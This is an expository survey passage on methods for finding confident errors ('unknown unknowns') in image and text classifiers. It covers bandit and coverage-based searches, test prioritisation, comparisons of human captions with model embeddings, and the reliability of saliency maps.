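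The case for discounting old rewards at all is less clear. If two of the eight draws from the same group of 20 were errors, worth 0.8 each, and the other six lost 0.2 each, the plain average is 0.05. With the discount, the average is about 0.005 if the two errors came first and about 0.10 if they came last. But the draws were random, so their order doesn't affect how promising the 12 remaining pictures are. The discount also lowers n, which raises the uncertainty bonus for groups the search has already used heavily. This may partly explain why it works in practice.

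### The cat-and-dog experiment

Lakkaraju and colleagues tested the method on their colour-biased photographs of cats and dogs, with "cat" as the critical class. They described each photograph with a list of ones and zeros showing which superpixels, or small patches of similar neighbouring pixels, it contained. The main classifier was a decision tree. The budget allowed people to label 20% of the pictures above the confidence threshold of 0.65.

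They first checked whether the groups concentrated the errors, using entropy:

entropy = −Σ p_k · log₂ p_k

Here p_k is the share of all unknown unknowns that falls in group k. The entropy is 0 if one group holds all the errors and 4 if 16 groups hold equal shares. Across the photographs and three text collections, the entropy was 32–37% lower than for random groups of the same number and sizes. For example, a 35% drop from 4 gives 2.6, the entropy of errors spread evenly over about six groups instead of 16. The grouping therefore concentrates the errors usefully but is far from separating them cleanly. The entropy was also lower than with k-means, a standard clustering algorithm, whether k-means used features, confidence scores or both.

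The search itself was judged by its regret, which is the reward it missed compared with an ideal search that always draws from the group with the highest expected utility. Given the same groups, the new bandit had the lowest regret of all the bandit algorithms on the photographs, averaged over 100 runs. It also had the lowest regret on two of the three text collections. On the third, Amazon reviews, discounted UCB did slightly better with its constant set to 0.5, but its results depended heavily on that constant.

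The complete method also had lower regret than random sampling, labelling the pictures the classifier was least confident about first, and two searches for the pictures most unlike the training data. Unlike the new method, those two searches had access to the training data. One illustration shows three of the new method's groups, which turned out to be white chihuahuas, white cats and brown dogs. The search drew repeatedly from both groups of dogs until it ran out of chihuahuas, and seldom returned to the white cats, most of which the classifier had classified correctly.

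This was a favourable test. The planted bias concerned colour, which patches of similar pixels represent well, so the second assumption very likely held. Most dogs are not black, so the classifier probably made a great many of these errors, which made them much easier to find than one missed page in 20,000.

### Whether a near-duplicate is worth anything

If the search has already found ten white chihuahuas, an eleventh still earns the full 0.8. Bansal and Weld (2018), in *A Coverage-Based Utility Model for Identifying Unknown Unknowns*, object that this reward favours the wrong kind of search. A developer learns more from the first example of a new blind spot than from another example of a familiar one. Five errors that show how far a blind spot extends are also more informative than five from the same part of it, and an error on a common kind of picture matters more than one on an unusual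 picture. The original utility rewards all of these errors equally, so a bandit that has found a group with many errors is rewarded for staying there.

Bansal and Weld rebuilt the cat-and-dog data with the roles reversed, making "dog" the critical class and leaving completely black cats out of the training set. They identified these cats by having crowd workers rate each animal's blackness from 1 to 5. Most of the first five errors that an ideal bandit would return were striped tabby cats near what looks like a cage. This supports their objection and also shows that the classifier had a blind spot that they had not created, since striped cats were still in the training set.

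Their alternative rewards coverage. Each error found "explains" the pictures around it, and the utility of a set of finds is

U = Σ_x c_x · max_q sim(x, q)

The sum runs over every picture x in the search, and c_x is the classifier's confidence in its prediction for x. The maximum selects the error found so far, q, that is most similar to x. Similarity is 1 for identical pictures and falls towards 0 as the distance between them grows. If no errors have been found, U is zero.

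The effect appears in a small invented example with one group of four pictures and one group of two. Similarity is 0.9 within a group and 0.1 across groups, and every confidence is 1.

| Error found | Found before | Gain in coverage utility |
|---|---|---|
| One in the group of four | nothing | 1 + 3 × 0.9 + 2 × 0.1 = 3.9 |
| A second in the group of four | one in the group of four | 1 − 0.9 = 0.1 |
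| One in the group of two | one in the group of four | (1 − 0.1) + (0.9 − 0.1) = 1.7 |

The second find in the large group adds almost nothing, because the first one already explains that picture to a degree of 0.9. A find in the small group adds 17 times as much. As a first find, it would have scored 1 + 0.9 + 4 × 0.1 = 2.3, less than the 3.9 for the first find in the large group, because it represents fewer pictures.

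The gain from any particular error never increases as more errors are found, because an error helps a picture only by the amount that its similarity exceeds the best similarity so far, and that best value never goes down. This property of diminishing returns is called submodularity. Finding the best possible set is still intractable, but if the locations of all the errors were known, a search that took the largest gain at each step would be guaranteed at least 1 − 1/e, or about 63%, of the best possible utility.

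A real search doesn't know where the errors are, so Bansal and Weld multiply each picture's gain by an estimate of the chance that it is an error, and ask about the picture with the highest product. The estimate starts from the classifier's confidence and changes with the answers from the picture's cluster:

new estimate = (λ · starting estimate + errors found in cluster) / (λ + pictures checked in cluster)

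The constant λ sets how many checked pictures the starting estimate counts as. With λ = 10 and a starting estimate of 0.2, finding four errors among five checked pictures raises the estimate to (2 + 4) / 15 = 0.4. The 63% guarantee no longer applies, because any query may select a picture the classifier got right and gain nothing.

| Dataset | Gain over the bandit | Share of the utility reached by an all-knowing greedy search |
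|---|---|---|
| Film texts, subjective or objective | 24% | 63% |
| Film reviews, positive or negative | 43% | 59% |
| Amazon reviews | 42% | 74% |
| Cats and dogs | 46% | 48% |

The gain over the bandit mostly shows that a search does better on the measure it was built for. The comparison with the all-knowing search is more informative. On the photographs, the search made its largest gain over the bandit but reached the lowest share of what was achievable.

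### The trouble with ranking by uncertainty

Uncertainty ranking, which has people label the pictures the classifier is least confident about first, also beat the bandit on coverage utility in all four datasets. Lakkaraju and colleagues had found the opposite on the photographs when they measured regret. In *A Region Selection Model to Identify Unknown Unknowns in Image Datasets*, Dong, Zhang and Demartini counted the errors found in pictures of cats and dogs. Uncertainty ranking again did better than the bandit, and about as well as the coverage search.

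The threshold probably explains this result, which seems odd because uncertainty sampling is supposed to miss unknown unknowns. All of these searches start from pictures with a confidence above 0.65, so the "least confident" pictures are those scored at 0.66 or 0.67. Errors are common at that level even if the scores are accurate. These errors count as unknown unknowns by definition, although the classifier was barely confident in them.

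Maurer and Bennette (2018) make this their main complaint in *Facility Locations Utility for Uncovering Classifier Overconfidence*. A search that finds errors only as often as the confidence scores imply has confirmed that the scores are well calibrated and has found no defect. They would rather look for places where errors are more frequent than the scores imply. They also criticize the coverage utility because it rewards finding an error near confidently classified images, even if the classifier had low confidence on the error itself. A search can therefore score well by collecting many easy, low-confidence errors.

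In Maurer and Bennette's experiments, uncertainty ranking beat even the coverage search on the coverage search's own utility measure, whereas Bansal and Weld had found the coverage search ahead. Maurer and Bennette drew 1,000 random samples of 1,000 items from each of the same four datasets and allowed 100 queries per sample. The conflicting results may be due to the smaller samples and, for the photographs, may also be due to the different classifier.

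Their own utility adds a reward for each error found and subtracts a penalty for leaving parts of the collection far from any find:

W = Σ_q log(1 / (1 − c_q)) − average distance from each picture to the nearest error found

Finding an error earns a reward of about 1.0 if the classifier's confidence was 0.65 and 3.0 if it was 0.95. The method estimates where errors are likely by refitting a small statistical model after every answer, instead of counting errors in fixed clusters.

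To compare searches fairly, the researchers divide the number of errors found by the number that the confidence scores predict for the pictures checked. Ten pictures at confidence 0.9 should contain one error, so finding three gives a ratio of 3. On the two film datasets, where the classifiers were most overconfident just above the threshold, all the searches reached similar ratios. On cats and dogs, where the classifier was also overconfident at high scores, the new search's median ratio was 1.2 times that of the coverage search and 1.6 times that of the bandit search and of uncertainty ranking.

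This ratio is the best of the measures for the problem of confident errors, because a search can't raise it just by picking pictures with low confidence scores. But it doesn't measure variety, so a search that returned a hundred pictures of tabbies would still get a very high ratio if the classifier was overconfident about them.

### Features that can separate the errors

Bansal and Weld compressed the raw pixels of each photograph to fewer numbers and measured the distance between photographs on those numbers. Two photographs are close if they have similar colours in similar places. A photograph with a white dog on the left may be far from one with the same dog on the right, and close to one with a white cat on the same sofa. This could explain why the coverage search reached only 48% of the achievable utility on photographs, although Bansal and Weld did not test other features. Maurer and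 Bennette also used compressed pixels.

Dong and colleagues represented each image by its embedding from ResNet50, a network pretrained on ImageNet, instead of by its pixels. Their method first splits the embeddings into two clusters, one for each label, and people label the images where the clusters disagree with the original classifier. Those labels train the helper network to tell cats from dogs itself, and people then label the images where it still disagrees with the original classifier. This repeats until the budget runs out. On 5,000 test photographs, the method found more errors than the bandit, the coverage search or uncertainty ranking.

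Much of the advantage probably comes from the helper, ResNet50. It was trained on ImageNet, which includes more than a hundred breeds of dog, so it can tell cats from dogs very well. The classifier under test was a small five-layer network trained without any images of black cats. Comparing a weak classifier with a strong one will reveal many of the weak one's mistakes, but a developer who had the strong one would normally use it instead. The approach is more useful when the second model is a poor replacement for the first but makes different mistakes. *MetaSel* (2025) estimates which inputs a fine-tuned network (one given extra training for a new task) gets wrong by comparing it with the original network. Across 68 test cases, it found more errors than ten other methods with the same labeling budget.

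Dong and colleagues also varied the confidence threshold. Their search was 81% accurate at 0.65 and 85% at 0.75, but 68% at 0.85 and 40% at 0.95. They describe the method as better at higher thresholds, which doesn't fit these figures. The most confident errors were evidently harder to find, or there were fewer of them.

### When people give the wrong label

Every utility so far assumes the oracle's answer is correct. This matters more here than in ordinary labelling because the classifier's errors are rare. Suppose people check 100 pictures, 10 of which the classifier got wrong, and give the wrong answer 30% of the time. On average, they will find 7 of the errors and miss 3, but they will also report errors in 27 of the 90 pictures the classifier got right. About four in five of the reported errors would be false, and each false report would send the search to an area with nothing to find.

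Dong and colleagues tested their search with simulated labellers who were wrong 5% to 30% of the time. At 30%, it found about 320 errors, while the coverage search found fewer than 200. It is hard to tell how much of this lead comes from robustness to wrong labels, since the strong helper network depends less on the labels than the other methods do.

Lakkaraju and colleagues suggest asking several people about each picture. If three people each err 5% of the time, independently, their majority is wrong 0.7% of the time. If each errs 30% of the time, the majority is wrong 22% of the time. This takes three answers per picture. In Dong and colleagues' simulation with several labellers, a third as many pictures got labels and every method found fewer errors. Repeated labelling doesn't help if people make the same mistake or if the picture is ambiguous, as many in CATS4ML were.

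### Ranking a whole test set

Software engineers work on a closely related problem called test input prioritisation. They rank all the unlabelled inputs so that people labelling from the top of the list find failures early. They usually count every error, whatever its confidence or class, and many of their methods use the training data and the network's internals. A popular score, DeepGini, is one minus the sum of the squared probabilities of all the labels. It is 0.495 for the invented grey dog, at confidence 0.55, and 0.095 for the white dog, at 0.95, so the white dog again ends up near the bottom of the list.

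In *Evaluating the Robustness of Test Selection Methods for Deep Neural Networks*, Hu, Guo and colleagues (2023) tested eight ranking methods on five datasets. They used an evolutionary algorithm to generate inputs that the networks got wrong with high confidence. Adding these to the ordinary test data reduced the methods' effectiveness by 39.80% on average. Adding inputs that the networks got right with low confidence reduced it by 52.49%, because people wasted labels on them. The inputs were artificial, so the results show that the methods can fail badly, but not how often they do on ordinary photographs.

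Several later methods try to rank confident errors higher. *FAST* (2024) is based on the idea that some of a network's internal features add noise and make its scores overconfident. With those features removed, *FAST* found over 13.63% more errors than methods that use uncertainty alone, at small labeling budgets. *When Ambiguity Meets Atypicality* (Li, Chen and colleagues, 2026) scores a picture by its position among the training pictures in the learned representation. The score is high if the picture is about as close to another class as to the predicted one, and also if it is far from everything in the predicted class. The second condition is meant to catch confident errors. In 18 comparisons with 23 other methods, on images and text, this method ranked first 14 times and second 4 times.

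This method could catch a white dog if the classifier's learned representation still records shape, because the dog would then sit apart from the white cats. If the classifier has kept only colour, the dog will sit among the cats, and no measure of distance in that representation can pick it out. The method therefore relies on the second assumption of Lakkaraju and colleagues, and methods that use the classifier's own features are the most vulnerable if that assumption is false.

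### Counting faults instead of failures

Software testing researchers have also objected to near-duplicates. *SETS* (2026) selects inputs for diversity as well as uncertainty, because a search for uncertain inputs alone may return many failures with the same underlying cause. In *CAFD*, Abbasishahkoo, Dadkhah and Briand (2026) call raw failure counts highly misleading for the same reason. They cluster the failing images and count how many clusters a search reaches, treating each cluster as one fault.

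One ranking method combines the network's outputs and the distance to training pictures with a score for what each picture shows. The score uses words that CLIP, a network trained on pictures with captions, supplies for the picture. Each word has a failure ratio, which is the share of training pictures matching it that the classifier got wrong. When 1% of the ImageNet test set was labelled, or 500 pictures, this method found about 405 distinct faults, equal to 81% of the number of pictures labelled. Uncertainty ranking by the top score alone reached 74%, or about 370 faults, and DeepGini reached 76%. These simpler methods come surprisingly close, given that they need neither the training data nor a second network.

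The failure ratio would not help with white dogs. It is computed from the training pictures, which contain no white dogs and on which the colour rule makes no mistakes. "White" would therefore have a failure ratio of zero and make a picture of a white dog look safer. A ratio computed from pictures that people have labelled during the search would avoid this, but it would start with no information.

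Engineers who test robots and self-driving cars face the same choice between likely failures and new ones. In *Coverage Aware Active Evaluation for Failure Discovery with Paired Systems*, Parashar, Luo and colleagues (2026) select test scenarios that are both likely to fail and unlike those already tried, predicting failure with a stand-in that is easier to run, such as a simulator. Their method found up to twice as many failures as random sampling and other adaptive searches.

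### How much to spend, and when to stop

An adaptive search is most useful when people can check only a small part of the collection. *Risk-Aware Adaptive Evaluation* (2026) shows this on 824 test trials, with failures weighted by their impact. With 50 trials, the best adaptive strategy achieved 86.1% of what a search that knew every failure in advance could find, while spreading the trials evenly achieved 24.9%. With 700 trials, all the adaptive strategies achieved over 99%, and spreading the trials evenly achieved about 81%. The 20% budget in the cat-and-dog experiment falls between these two budgets, but a company with millions of photographs would be closer to the 50-trial case.

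None of the classifier searches above uses a rule for when to stop. The utility function of Lakkaraju and colleagues implies one, since at a cost of 0.2 per picture, a query is worth making only if the chance of an error is above 20%, but their search still spends its whole budget. *AdaStop* (2026) makes such a rule explicit. It keeps estimating how often people find errors and stops when that rate no longer justifies the cost.

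The stopping rule is risky for finding unknown unknowns when combined with DeepGini, the ranking that *AdaStop* uses by default. People see the uncertain pictures first, and the error rate falls as those run out. The search may then stop just before it reaches the pictures the classifier is confident about, leaving all the white dogs unlabeled. The rule would be safer with a search that samples from every group before stopping, though that search could still miss a rare blind spot inside a large group.

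Asking people a different question can also reduce the number of labels needed. In *Active Slice Discovery in Large Language Models*, Zhang, Wald and colleagues (2025) assume that the true labels are already available and ask people whether an example belongs to a particular group of errors. A second model learns from these answers to recognise the group, and people then label the examples it is least sure about. This uncertainty sampling works well because it uses the second model's uncertainty about group membership, which is unrelated to the original classifier's misplaced confidence. For some groups, 2–10% of the membership labels were enough for competitive accuracy.

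The experiments used online comments that people had rated for toxicity, and the groups came from existing human labels. Groups with a recognisable vocabulary, such as comments that mention women or Christians, were easy to learn from a few hundred answers. For groups defined by readers' reactions, such as sadness, learning hardly improved with fewer than 1,000 answers. In photographs, "white dog" is presumably closer to the easy-to-learn groups, provided someone has already found the first few examples and noticed what they have in common.

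## Comparing what people see with what the model uses

Someone who labels a photograph "dog" leaves out the animal's colour and everything around it. Some methods ask people for a fuller description and compare it with how the classifier treats the same photograph. If people describe a photograph much as they describe other photographs of dogs, but the classifier's embedding of it lies among those of white cats, the classifier's answer needs checking.

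People seem to agree with each other well enough for this comparison to work. In *Do Machines Fail Like Humans?* (2026), people and models classified distorted images, and one person's mistakes predicted another person's answers better than they predicted a model's. This suggests that people rely on similar visual features and that models rely partly on different ones. But a classifier can be right while using features that people don't, so a difference in features isn't always an error.

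### Two lists of neighbours

*Iterative Human-in-the-Loop Discovery of Unknown Unknowns in Image Datasets* (Han, Dong and Demartini, 2021) uses ordinary captions as the human description. In its example, a classifier with only the labels "zebra", "bird" and "train" calls an airplane a bird with confidence 0.999. People writing captions aren't limited to those labels, so they will probably write "airplane".

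Five people describe each picture. Software extracts the nouns, turns plurals into singulars and merges synonyms such as "airplane" and "aeroplane". A specific word also adds partly to the count of a more general one, so "pigeon" counts towards "bird". Each noun then gets a weight:

weight = (count of this noun / count of all nouns for the picture) · log(number of pictures / number of pictures with this noun)

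The second factor reduces the weight of common words. If "sky" occurs in half the pictures and "giraffe" in a sixth of them, the factor is 0.69 for "sky" and 1.79 for "giraffe". The picture's full list of weights is its position in a human space, and its embedding is its position in the machine space.

For every picture that the classifier labels with a confidence of at least 0.65, the method ranks the other pictures by similarity, once in each space, and compares the top 100 of the two lists. The measure is rank-biased overlap, which gives more weight to the top of the lists. Corsi and Urbano (2024), in *The Treatment of Ties in Rank-Biased Overlap*, write it as

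overlap = ((1 − p) / p) · Σ_d A_d · p^d

where A_d is the share of the first d items that the two lists have in common, and p, between 0 and 1, sets how slowly the weight falls with depth. Identical lists score 1 and lists with nothing in common score 0.

In an invented example with p = 0.5, the classifier mistakes a plane for a bird and labels a zebra correctly. P, B and Z stand for other pictures of planes, birds and zebras.

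- The plane's nearest neighbours are P1, P2, P3, B1 in the human space and B1, B2, P1, B3 in the machine space.
- The zebra's are Z1, Z2, Z3, Z4 in the human space and Z1, Z3, Z2, Z5 in the machine space.

| Depth | Weight | Plane: share in common | Zebra: share in common |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.5 | 0 | 1 |
| 2 | 0.25 | 0 | 1/2 |
| 3 | 0.125 | 1/3 | 1 |
| 4 | 0.0625 | 1/2 | 3/4 |
| Weighted sum | | 0.07 | 0.80 |

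All the deeper positions together could add at most 0.06, so the plane's overlap stays far below the zebra's. The method moves the 100 pictures with the lowest overlap into the training set and labels each with the noun its captions mention most. It then retrains the classifier, draws a new test set and starts again.

### An experiment with three missing classes

Han and colleagues used pictures of six classes from COCO, a public collection of everyday photographs. The first training set had about 1,000 pictures of birds, zebras and trains, and none of airplanes, giraffes or clocks. Each test set had about 1,000 pictures spread evenly over all six classes. The classifier was a support vector machine, a standard method that draws boundaries between classes, with ResNet50 embeddings as input.

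The researchers ran two versions. One added only pictures of the three missing classes, which assumes someone already knows what is missing. The other added the pictures with the lowest overlap.

Accuracy started at 0.46, because the classifier had no correct label for half the test pictures. It reached 0.83 by iteration 5 when the missing classes were given, and 0.82 by iteration 10 when they weren't. Later iterations added only one or two points. About 100 training pictures of a missing class were enough for most of the improvement on that class. The error rate on the three original classes rose from about 6% to between 11% and 12%, presumably because the classifier now chose among six labels instead of three.

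The classifier became less confident in the errors it still made. At the start, its average confidence was 0.785 when it was wrong about a missing class and 0.678 when it was wrong about a familiar one. Its confidence in missing-class errors fell sharply over the next two iterations. It reached the level for familiar-class errors by iteration 2 when the missing classes were given, and by iteration 9 when they weren't. Many unknown unknowns had thus become known unknowns, so Han and colleagues suggest a few rounds of their method followed by ordinary uncertainty sampling.

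For the same number of selected pictures, the version without advance knowledge found more unknown unknowns than the bandit or coverage searches. But up to about 500 pictures, retraining on the coverage search's selections produced a better classifier, because they were spread more evenly over the missing classes. Beyond 500, retraining on Han and colleagues' selections worked better.

The ranking looks weak. In the first round, 55 of the 100 selected pictures came from missing classes, compared with 51% of the whole test set, so picking at random would have done almost as well. The share among confidently labelled pictures was probably lower, so the ranking may have helped more than this comparison suggests.

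A likely weakness of the overlap measure is that it compares individual pictures rather than kinds of picture. Each test set had about 167 zebras, so both lists for a zebra could contain only zebras and still differ. If the two lists ranked the zebras in unrelated orders, their top tens would share only about 6% of their pictures. A support vector machine also doesn't compute its own embedding, so the machine space appears to be ResNet50's, which stays the same however often the classifier is retrained. A low overlap would then be evidence of where ResNet50 and people differ, but much weaker evidence of what the classifier learned from its three classes.

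### What the captions would cost

Han and colleagues used existing COCO captions rather than involving a crowd in the experiment. Chen, Fang and colleagues (*Microsoft COCO Captions*, 2015) had collected these captions on Mechanical Turk by asking workers to describe all the important parts of a scene in at least eight words.

A real run would need about 5,000 captions per round, because any of the 1,000 test pictures can turn up as a neighbour and each needs five descriptions. The accuracy at iteration 5 comes after four rounds of additions, which would take about 20,000 captions to add 400 training pictures. By iteration 10, nine rounds would have taken about 45,000 captions to add 900 pictures. The caption counts would be somewhat lower if some pictures reappeared in later test sets and their captions could be reused.

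The bandit and coverage searches need only one label per selected picture, so the comparison leaves out most of the human work. With a fifth of the 5,000 answers, people could label all 1,000 test pictures and find every error. The captions already contain those labels. The method uses the most frequent noun as the label for each of the 100 pictures it selects, and it could do the same for the other 900 and compare those labels with the classifier's answers. The neighbour lists are therefore hard to justify when a noun is enough to determine the label, and the method makes most sense for collections that already have captions.

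The comparison also depends on what people mention. Chen and colleagues found that people usually mention an elephant if there is one, but use adjectives such as "bright" inconsistently. If each person mentions a detail with probability q, independently of the others, the chance that at least one of five people mentions it is 1 − (1 − q)^5, which is 97% for q = 0.5 and 67% for q = 0.2.

White dogs should be an easy case. Nearly everyone would write "dog", and the software ignores adjectives, so a white dog's neighbours would be dogs of all colours in the human space but mostly white cats in the machine space.

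### What the model should know and what it really knows

A low overlap marks a picture as suspicious but doesn't show why. In *What Should You Know?*, Sharifi Noorian, Qiu and colleagues (2022) built a system called Scalpel-HS that also asks people for the reason, and applied it to scene recognition. In their main example, a classifier labels a kitchen "conference room". A saliency map, which colours each pixel by its estimated influence on the answer, highlights a chair and the ceiling but not the microwave, oven, counter or sink.

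Software first turns each picture into a scene graph, a list of objects and the relations between them. The relations matter because a sink next to an oven suggests a kitchen, while a sink next to a mirror suggests a bathroom. The system then groups the pictures by appearance and content, and picks one from each group for people to examine. The number of groups equals the number of pictures the budget allows.

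Different workers do two tasks on each representative:

- **What the model should know.** Workers correct the scene graph, which is necessary because the software identifies only about a third of objects correctly. They rate how relevant each object and relation is to the scene, add any that are missing, and choose the smallest set that would be enough to recognise the scene.
- **What the model really knows.** Workers see the saliency map, draw boxes around the highlighted things, name them and rate their relevance.

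The system combines the answers into triples of true scene, concept and predicted scene. (Kitchen, −oven, conference room) means the classifier failed to use the oven and labelled the kitchen a conference room. (Conference room, +sofa, living room) means it relied on a sofa and labelled the conference room a living room. The system then flags other pictures in the same group as probable errors of the same kind if the classifier labelled them confidently.

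To test this, Sharifi Noorian and colleagues planted nine biases in 60,000 training photographs of indoor scenes from the Places collection. Three biases made an object misleading. For example, the researchers removed beds from the training data for every scene except bedrooms, so a bed became a strong sign of a bedroom. The other six hid something relevant, such as ovens in kitchens. The researchers trained two standard networks, ResNet and DenseNet, and tested them on other Places photographs and a second collection, MIT67. Workers annotated 300 pictures from each test set.

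The baselines were random selection, uncertainty ranking, two searches for pictures unlike the training data, and the bandit search. The bandit search was the best baseline overall. The table gives F1 scores for detecting unknown unknowns.

| Planted bias | Test pictures | ResNet: bandit | ResNet: Scalpel-HS | DenseNet: bandit | DenseNet: Scalpel-HS |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Misleading object | Places | 0.47 | 0.65 | 0.48 | 0.79 |
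| Misleading object | MIT67 | 0.51 | 0.62 | 0.40 | 0.62 |
| Overlooked object | Places | 0.59 | 0.60 | 0.60 | 0.62 |
| Overlooked object | MIT67 | 0.42 | 0.52 | 0.34 | 0.48 |

The average gain over the bandit is 31%, but it ranges from 3% to 64% and nearly vanishes for overlooked objects on Places.

The paper also reports finding two to three unknown unknowns for each annotated picture. On Places, ResNet made about 1,540 confident errors that matched the planted biases, and Scalpel-HS found about 60% of them, or roughly three per annotated picture. On MIT67, it found 42% of about 1,600, or just over two per annotated picture. (The paper gives 1,000 test pictures for Places, but its other figures imply about 10,000.) These errors were unusually common, which makes it easier to find more of them near a known one. Many flags were also wrong, and for overlooked objects on Places, only about half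 of the flagged pictures were errors of the kind described.

The descriptions varied just as much in quality. In the Places dataset, Scalpel-HS found all 98 living rooms that ResNet misclassified because of the sofa bias, with no false alarms. For conference rooms with a woman at a table, only 9% of the flags were correct. The companion page to *What Should You Know?* shows an incorrect description next to each of its examples. The system also found errors that nobody had planted, such as hospital rooms that the classifier labeled as bathrooms because of a sink and a counter.

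With 300 annotated pictures, the two human tasks together raised precision by 26% and recall by 10% over the automatic parts alone. The should-know task accounted for about 5% of each, a modest gain for a task that requires workers to check and extend a whole scene graph. Workers earned $1.15 each at an average of $10.25 an hour, which implies almost seven minutes per person, far longer than it takes to label a scene.

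Later methods get the concepts from other sources. *Debugging and Runtime Analysis of Neural Networks with VLMs (A Case Study)* (2025) uses a network trained on images and text to identify the concepts that a misclassified picture should have shown but did not, according to the classifier's embedding. *Abstraction Alignment* (2024) compares the relationships a model has learned with an existing graph of concepts made by people, such as a medical classification.

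### Pictures that look unusual to people

Both of these approaches start from one particular classifier. In *Perspective*, a later study by the same group, Sharifi Noorian, Qiu and colleagues (2023) looked for pictures likely to be difficult for any classifier. They asked people which pictures are atypical for their label and why. For example, a picture labelled "bird" is atypical if the bird appears only in a photograph that someone is holding.

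Whether a picture is atypical depends on the rest of the collection, which a worker normally can't see. The Perspective interface therefore shows the picture next to random examples of its class, representative examples, and similar-looking pictures from any class. In a trial with 50 workers per condition and six pictures per worker, those who saw all three kinds had the highest average precision but took longer on atypical pictures. The paper later calls the improvement significant, although its tests showed no significant difference in precision or recall.

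The main study used 117,000 pictures with the 23 labels from CATS4ML. An algorithm chose 10,000 that were likely to be atypical. The researchers judged 6,000 of these and crowd workers judged the rest, finding 1,925 atypical pictures in total. The researchers also listed 20 reasons a picture could be atypical and applied the list to a sample of 220 pictures, often giving a picture more than one reason.

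| Reason | Share of sampled atypical pictures |
|---|---|
| Object in an unusual context | 60% |
| Different medium, such as a drawing or a doll | 36% |
| Context typical of another class | 29% |
| Unusual shape or other attribute | 29% |
| Object mostly hidden | 21% |

Most of the atypical pictures were clear photographs with unexpected content, like a white dog in a collection of black ones. Almost none were atypical because of poor lighting.

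Classifiers did worse on atypical pictures. Commercial services from Google, Amazon and Microsoft included the right label in their top five for an average of 18% of atypical pictures and 27% of typical ones. Both figures are low partly because the services use their own label lists. The researchers also adapted three networks to 13 of the classes, and the best one got 43% of atypical pictures and 64% of typical ones right.

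However, typical pictures are far more numerous. If 19% of the pictures are atypical, as in the 10,000, these accuracies imply that almost three-quarters of the best network's errors are on typical pictures. Human judgements of atypicality are therefore useful for assembling a hard test set, but they would miss most of this network's mistakes. The study also didn't separate confident errors from uncertain ones.

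The researchers also compared people's reasons with saliency maps. The two agreed for a picture of a surfing athlete, which people had marked as resembling another class and the network classified as a canoe, apparently because of the water. In another picture, people thought a small helicopter in smoke was atypical for "firefighter", but the network classified it correctly, apparently because it had learned to associate smoke with that label.

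### Do saliency maps show what the model uses?

These explanations are only as good as the maps. Scalpel-HS and the atypicality study both used SmoothGrad, which starts from the gradient, the amount by which a class score would change if a pixel changed slightly. Gradient maps are noisy, so SmoothGrad adds random noise g to N copies of the picture x and averages their maps E:

E_smooth(x) = (1/N) · Σ E(x + g_i)

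Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (2018), in *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, proposed two tests. They replaced a trained network's weights with random numbers, and they trained a network on shuffled labels. A map that hardly changes can't be showing what the original network learned. Gradient maps passed, and SmoothGrad maps also changed substantially. Guided Backpropagation, another popular method, produced almost the same map with random weights. Its maps look much like the output of an edge detector, which doesn't use a classifier.

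Passing the sanity check is only weak evidence that a saliency map shows what the network uses. The textbook *Trustworthy Machine Learning* (2023) points out that SmoothGrad's map of a randomised network still looks like the output of a noisy edge detector, so a worker might see the outline of an oven and conclude that the network relies on it. *Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2021) found that the test's results also depend on the pictures used, and that Guided Backpropagation passes a modified version of the test.

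A more direct check is to delete the highlighted pixels and see whether the network's answer changes. *Toward Deployable Bangla Sign Language Recognition with Expert-Validated Data* (2026) did this on 200 pictures of hand signs with Grad-CAM, a method that makes coarser maps. The predicted probability fell about 2.6 times faster when the highlighted pixels were deleted first than when pixels were deleted at random. But *Faithful Faithfulness Evaluations* (2026) describes an earlier experiment in which Hooker and colleagues also retrained the network after deleting pixels, and several methods did little better than ranking the pixels at random. The result can depend on what replaces the deleted pixels.

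Checking whether the map highlights the right object is also not enough. *SVD-Fusion CAM* (2026) explains that an accurate map can highlight the background if the network relies on it. In the kitchen example, the highlighted ceiling could mean that the map is wrong, or that the map is right and the classifier is faulty.

The most relevant evidence concerns misleading features that the investigator doesn't know about. Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2022), in *Post hoc Explanations may be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation*, trained some networks to rely on a small text tag, a striped pattern or a blurred background, and others to ignore all three. They then showed both kinds of network pictures with the tag and measured how closely each map resembled an ideal one that highlights only the tag, where 1 is a perfect match. For SmoothGrad, the results were:

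| Pictures | Network relies on the tag | Network ignores the tag |
|---|---|---|
| Hand X-rays | 0.66 | 0.53 |
| Knee X-rays | 0.49 | 0.48 |
| Dog breeds | 0.76 | 0.73 |

For the knees and the dogs, SmoothGrad highlighted the tag almost as strongly when the network ignored it as when the network used it. A worker who named the highlighted object would report a misleading tag in both cases. None of the tested methods reliably revealed the blurred background.

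In the same study, 200 people rated from 1 to 5 how likely they were to recommend a dog-breed classifier. When the classifier relied on a misleading feature, people with SmoothGrad maps gave it a median rating of 3, whether or not anyone had warned them about such features, and people without maps gave it a 4. The maps seem to have made people more cautious, but not enough to reject the classifier. The only group that rejected it had been warned and used a method that tests for a concept named in advance. *Explainer Divergence Scores (EDS)* (2022) reaches the more favourable conclusion that some explanations may reveal unknown misleading features.

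Scalpel-HS found errors from planted biases, so SmoothGrad maps can help when people interpret them and the cause is an everyday object such as a bed. But its detection score also depends on grouping similar pictures, which works even if the named cause is wrong, so the triples are better treated as hypotheses.

One way to check them is to change the picture. *Do Saliency Maps Fail Dense Breasts?* (2026) tests whether a mammogram classifier relies on a lesion by filling in the lesion from the surrounding tissue. It measures how far the classifier's score drops and subtracts the average drop caused by filling in regions of the same shape elsewhere in the breast. An investigator could do the same with the sofa that supposedly led the classifier to label a conference room as a living room.

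White dogs need a different edit, one that darkens the coat but leaves the outline alone, so that only the colour changes. Colour and shape occupy the same pixels, so covering the dog would remove both, and even a perfect saliency map would highlight the dog whichever one the classifier used.

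## Grouping errors in an embedding space

Sharifi Noorian and colleagues had people explain one picture from each group of similar pictures, then applied each explanation to the rest of its group. In slice discovery, an algorithm first sorts a collection of labelled pictures into groups and ranks the groups by how badly the classifier does on them. A person then looks at the worst groups and tries to say what the pictures in each have in common.

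Most methods follow roughly the same steps:

1. Run the classifier on labelled pictures that it did not see in training, and note which ones it gets wrong.
2. Turn each picture into an embedding.
3. Compress the embeddings to fewer numbers (optional).
4. Cluster the pictures by their embeddings and by how the classifier did on them.
5. Rank the groups and show the worst ones to a person, who describes them.

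The pictures should be new to the classifier because it usually does better on the ones it learned from. *Where Does My Model Underperform?* (Johnson, Cabrera and colleagues, 2023), a later test of whether people draw correct conclusions from such groups, also gives the algorithm one true class at a time. For the class "dog", every error is then a dog that the classifier missed.

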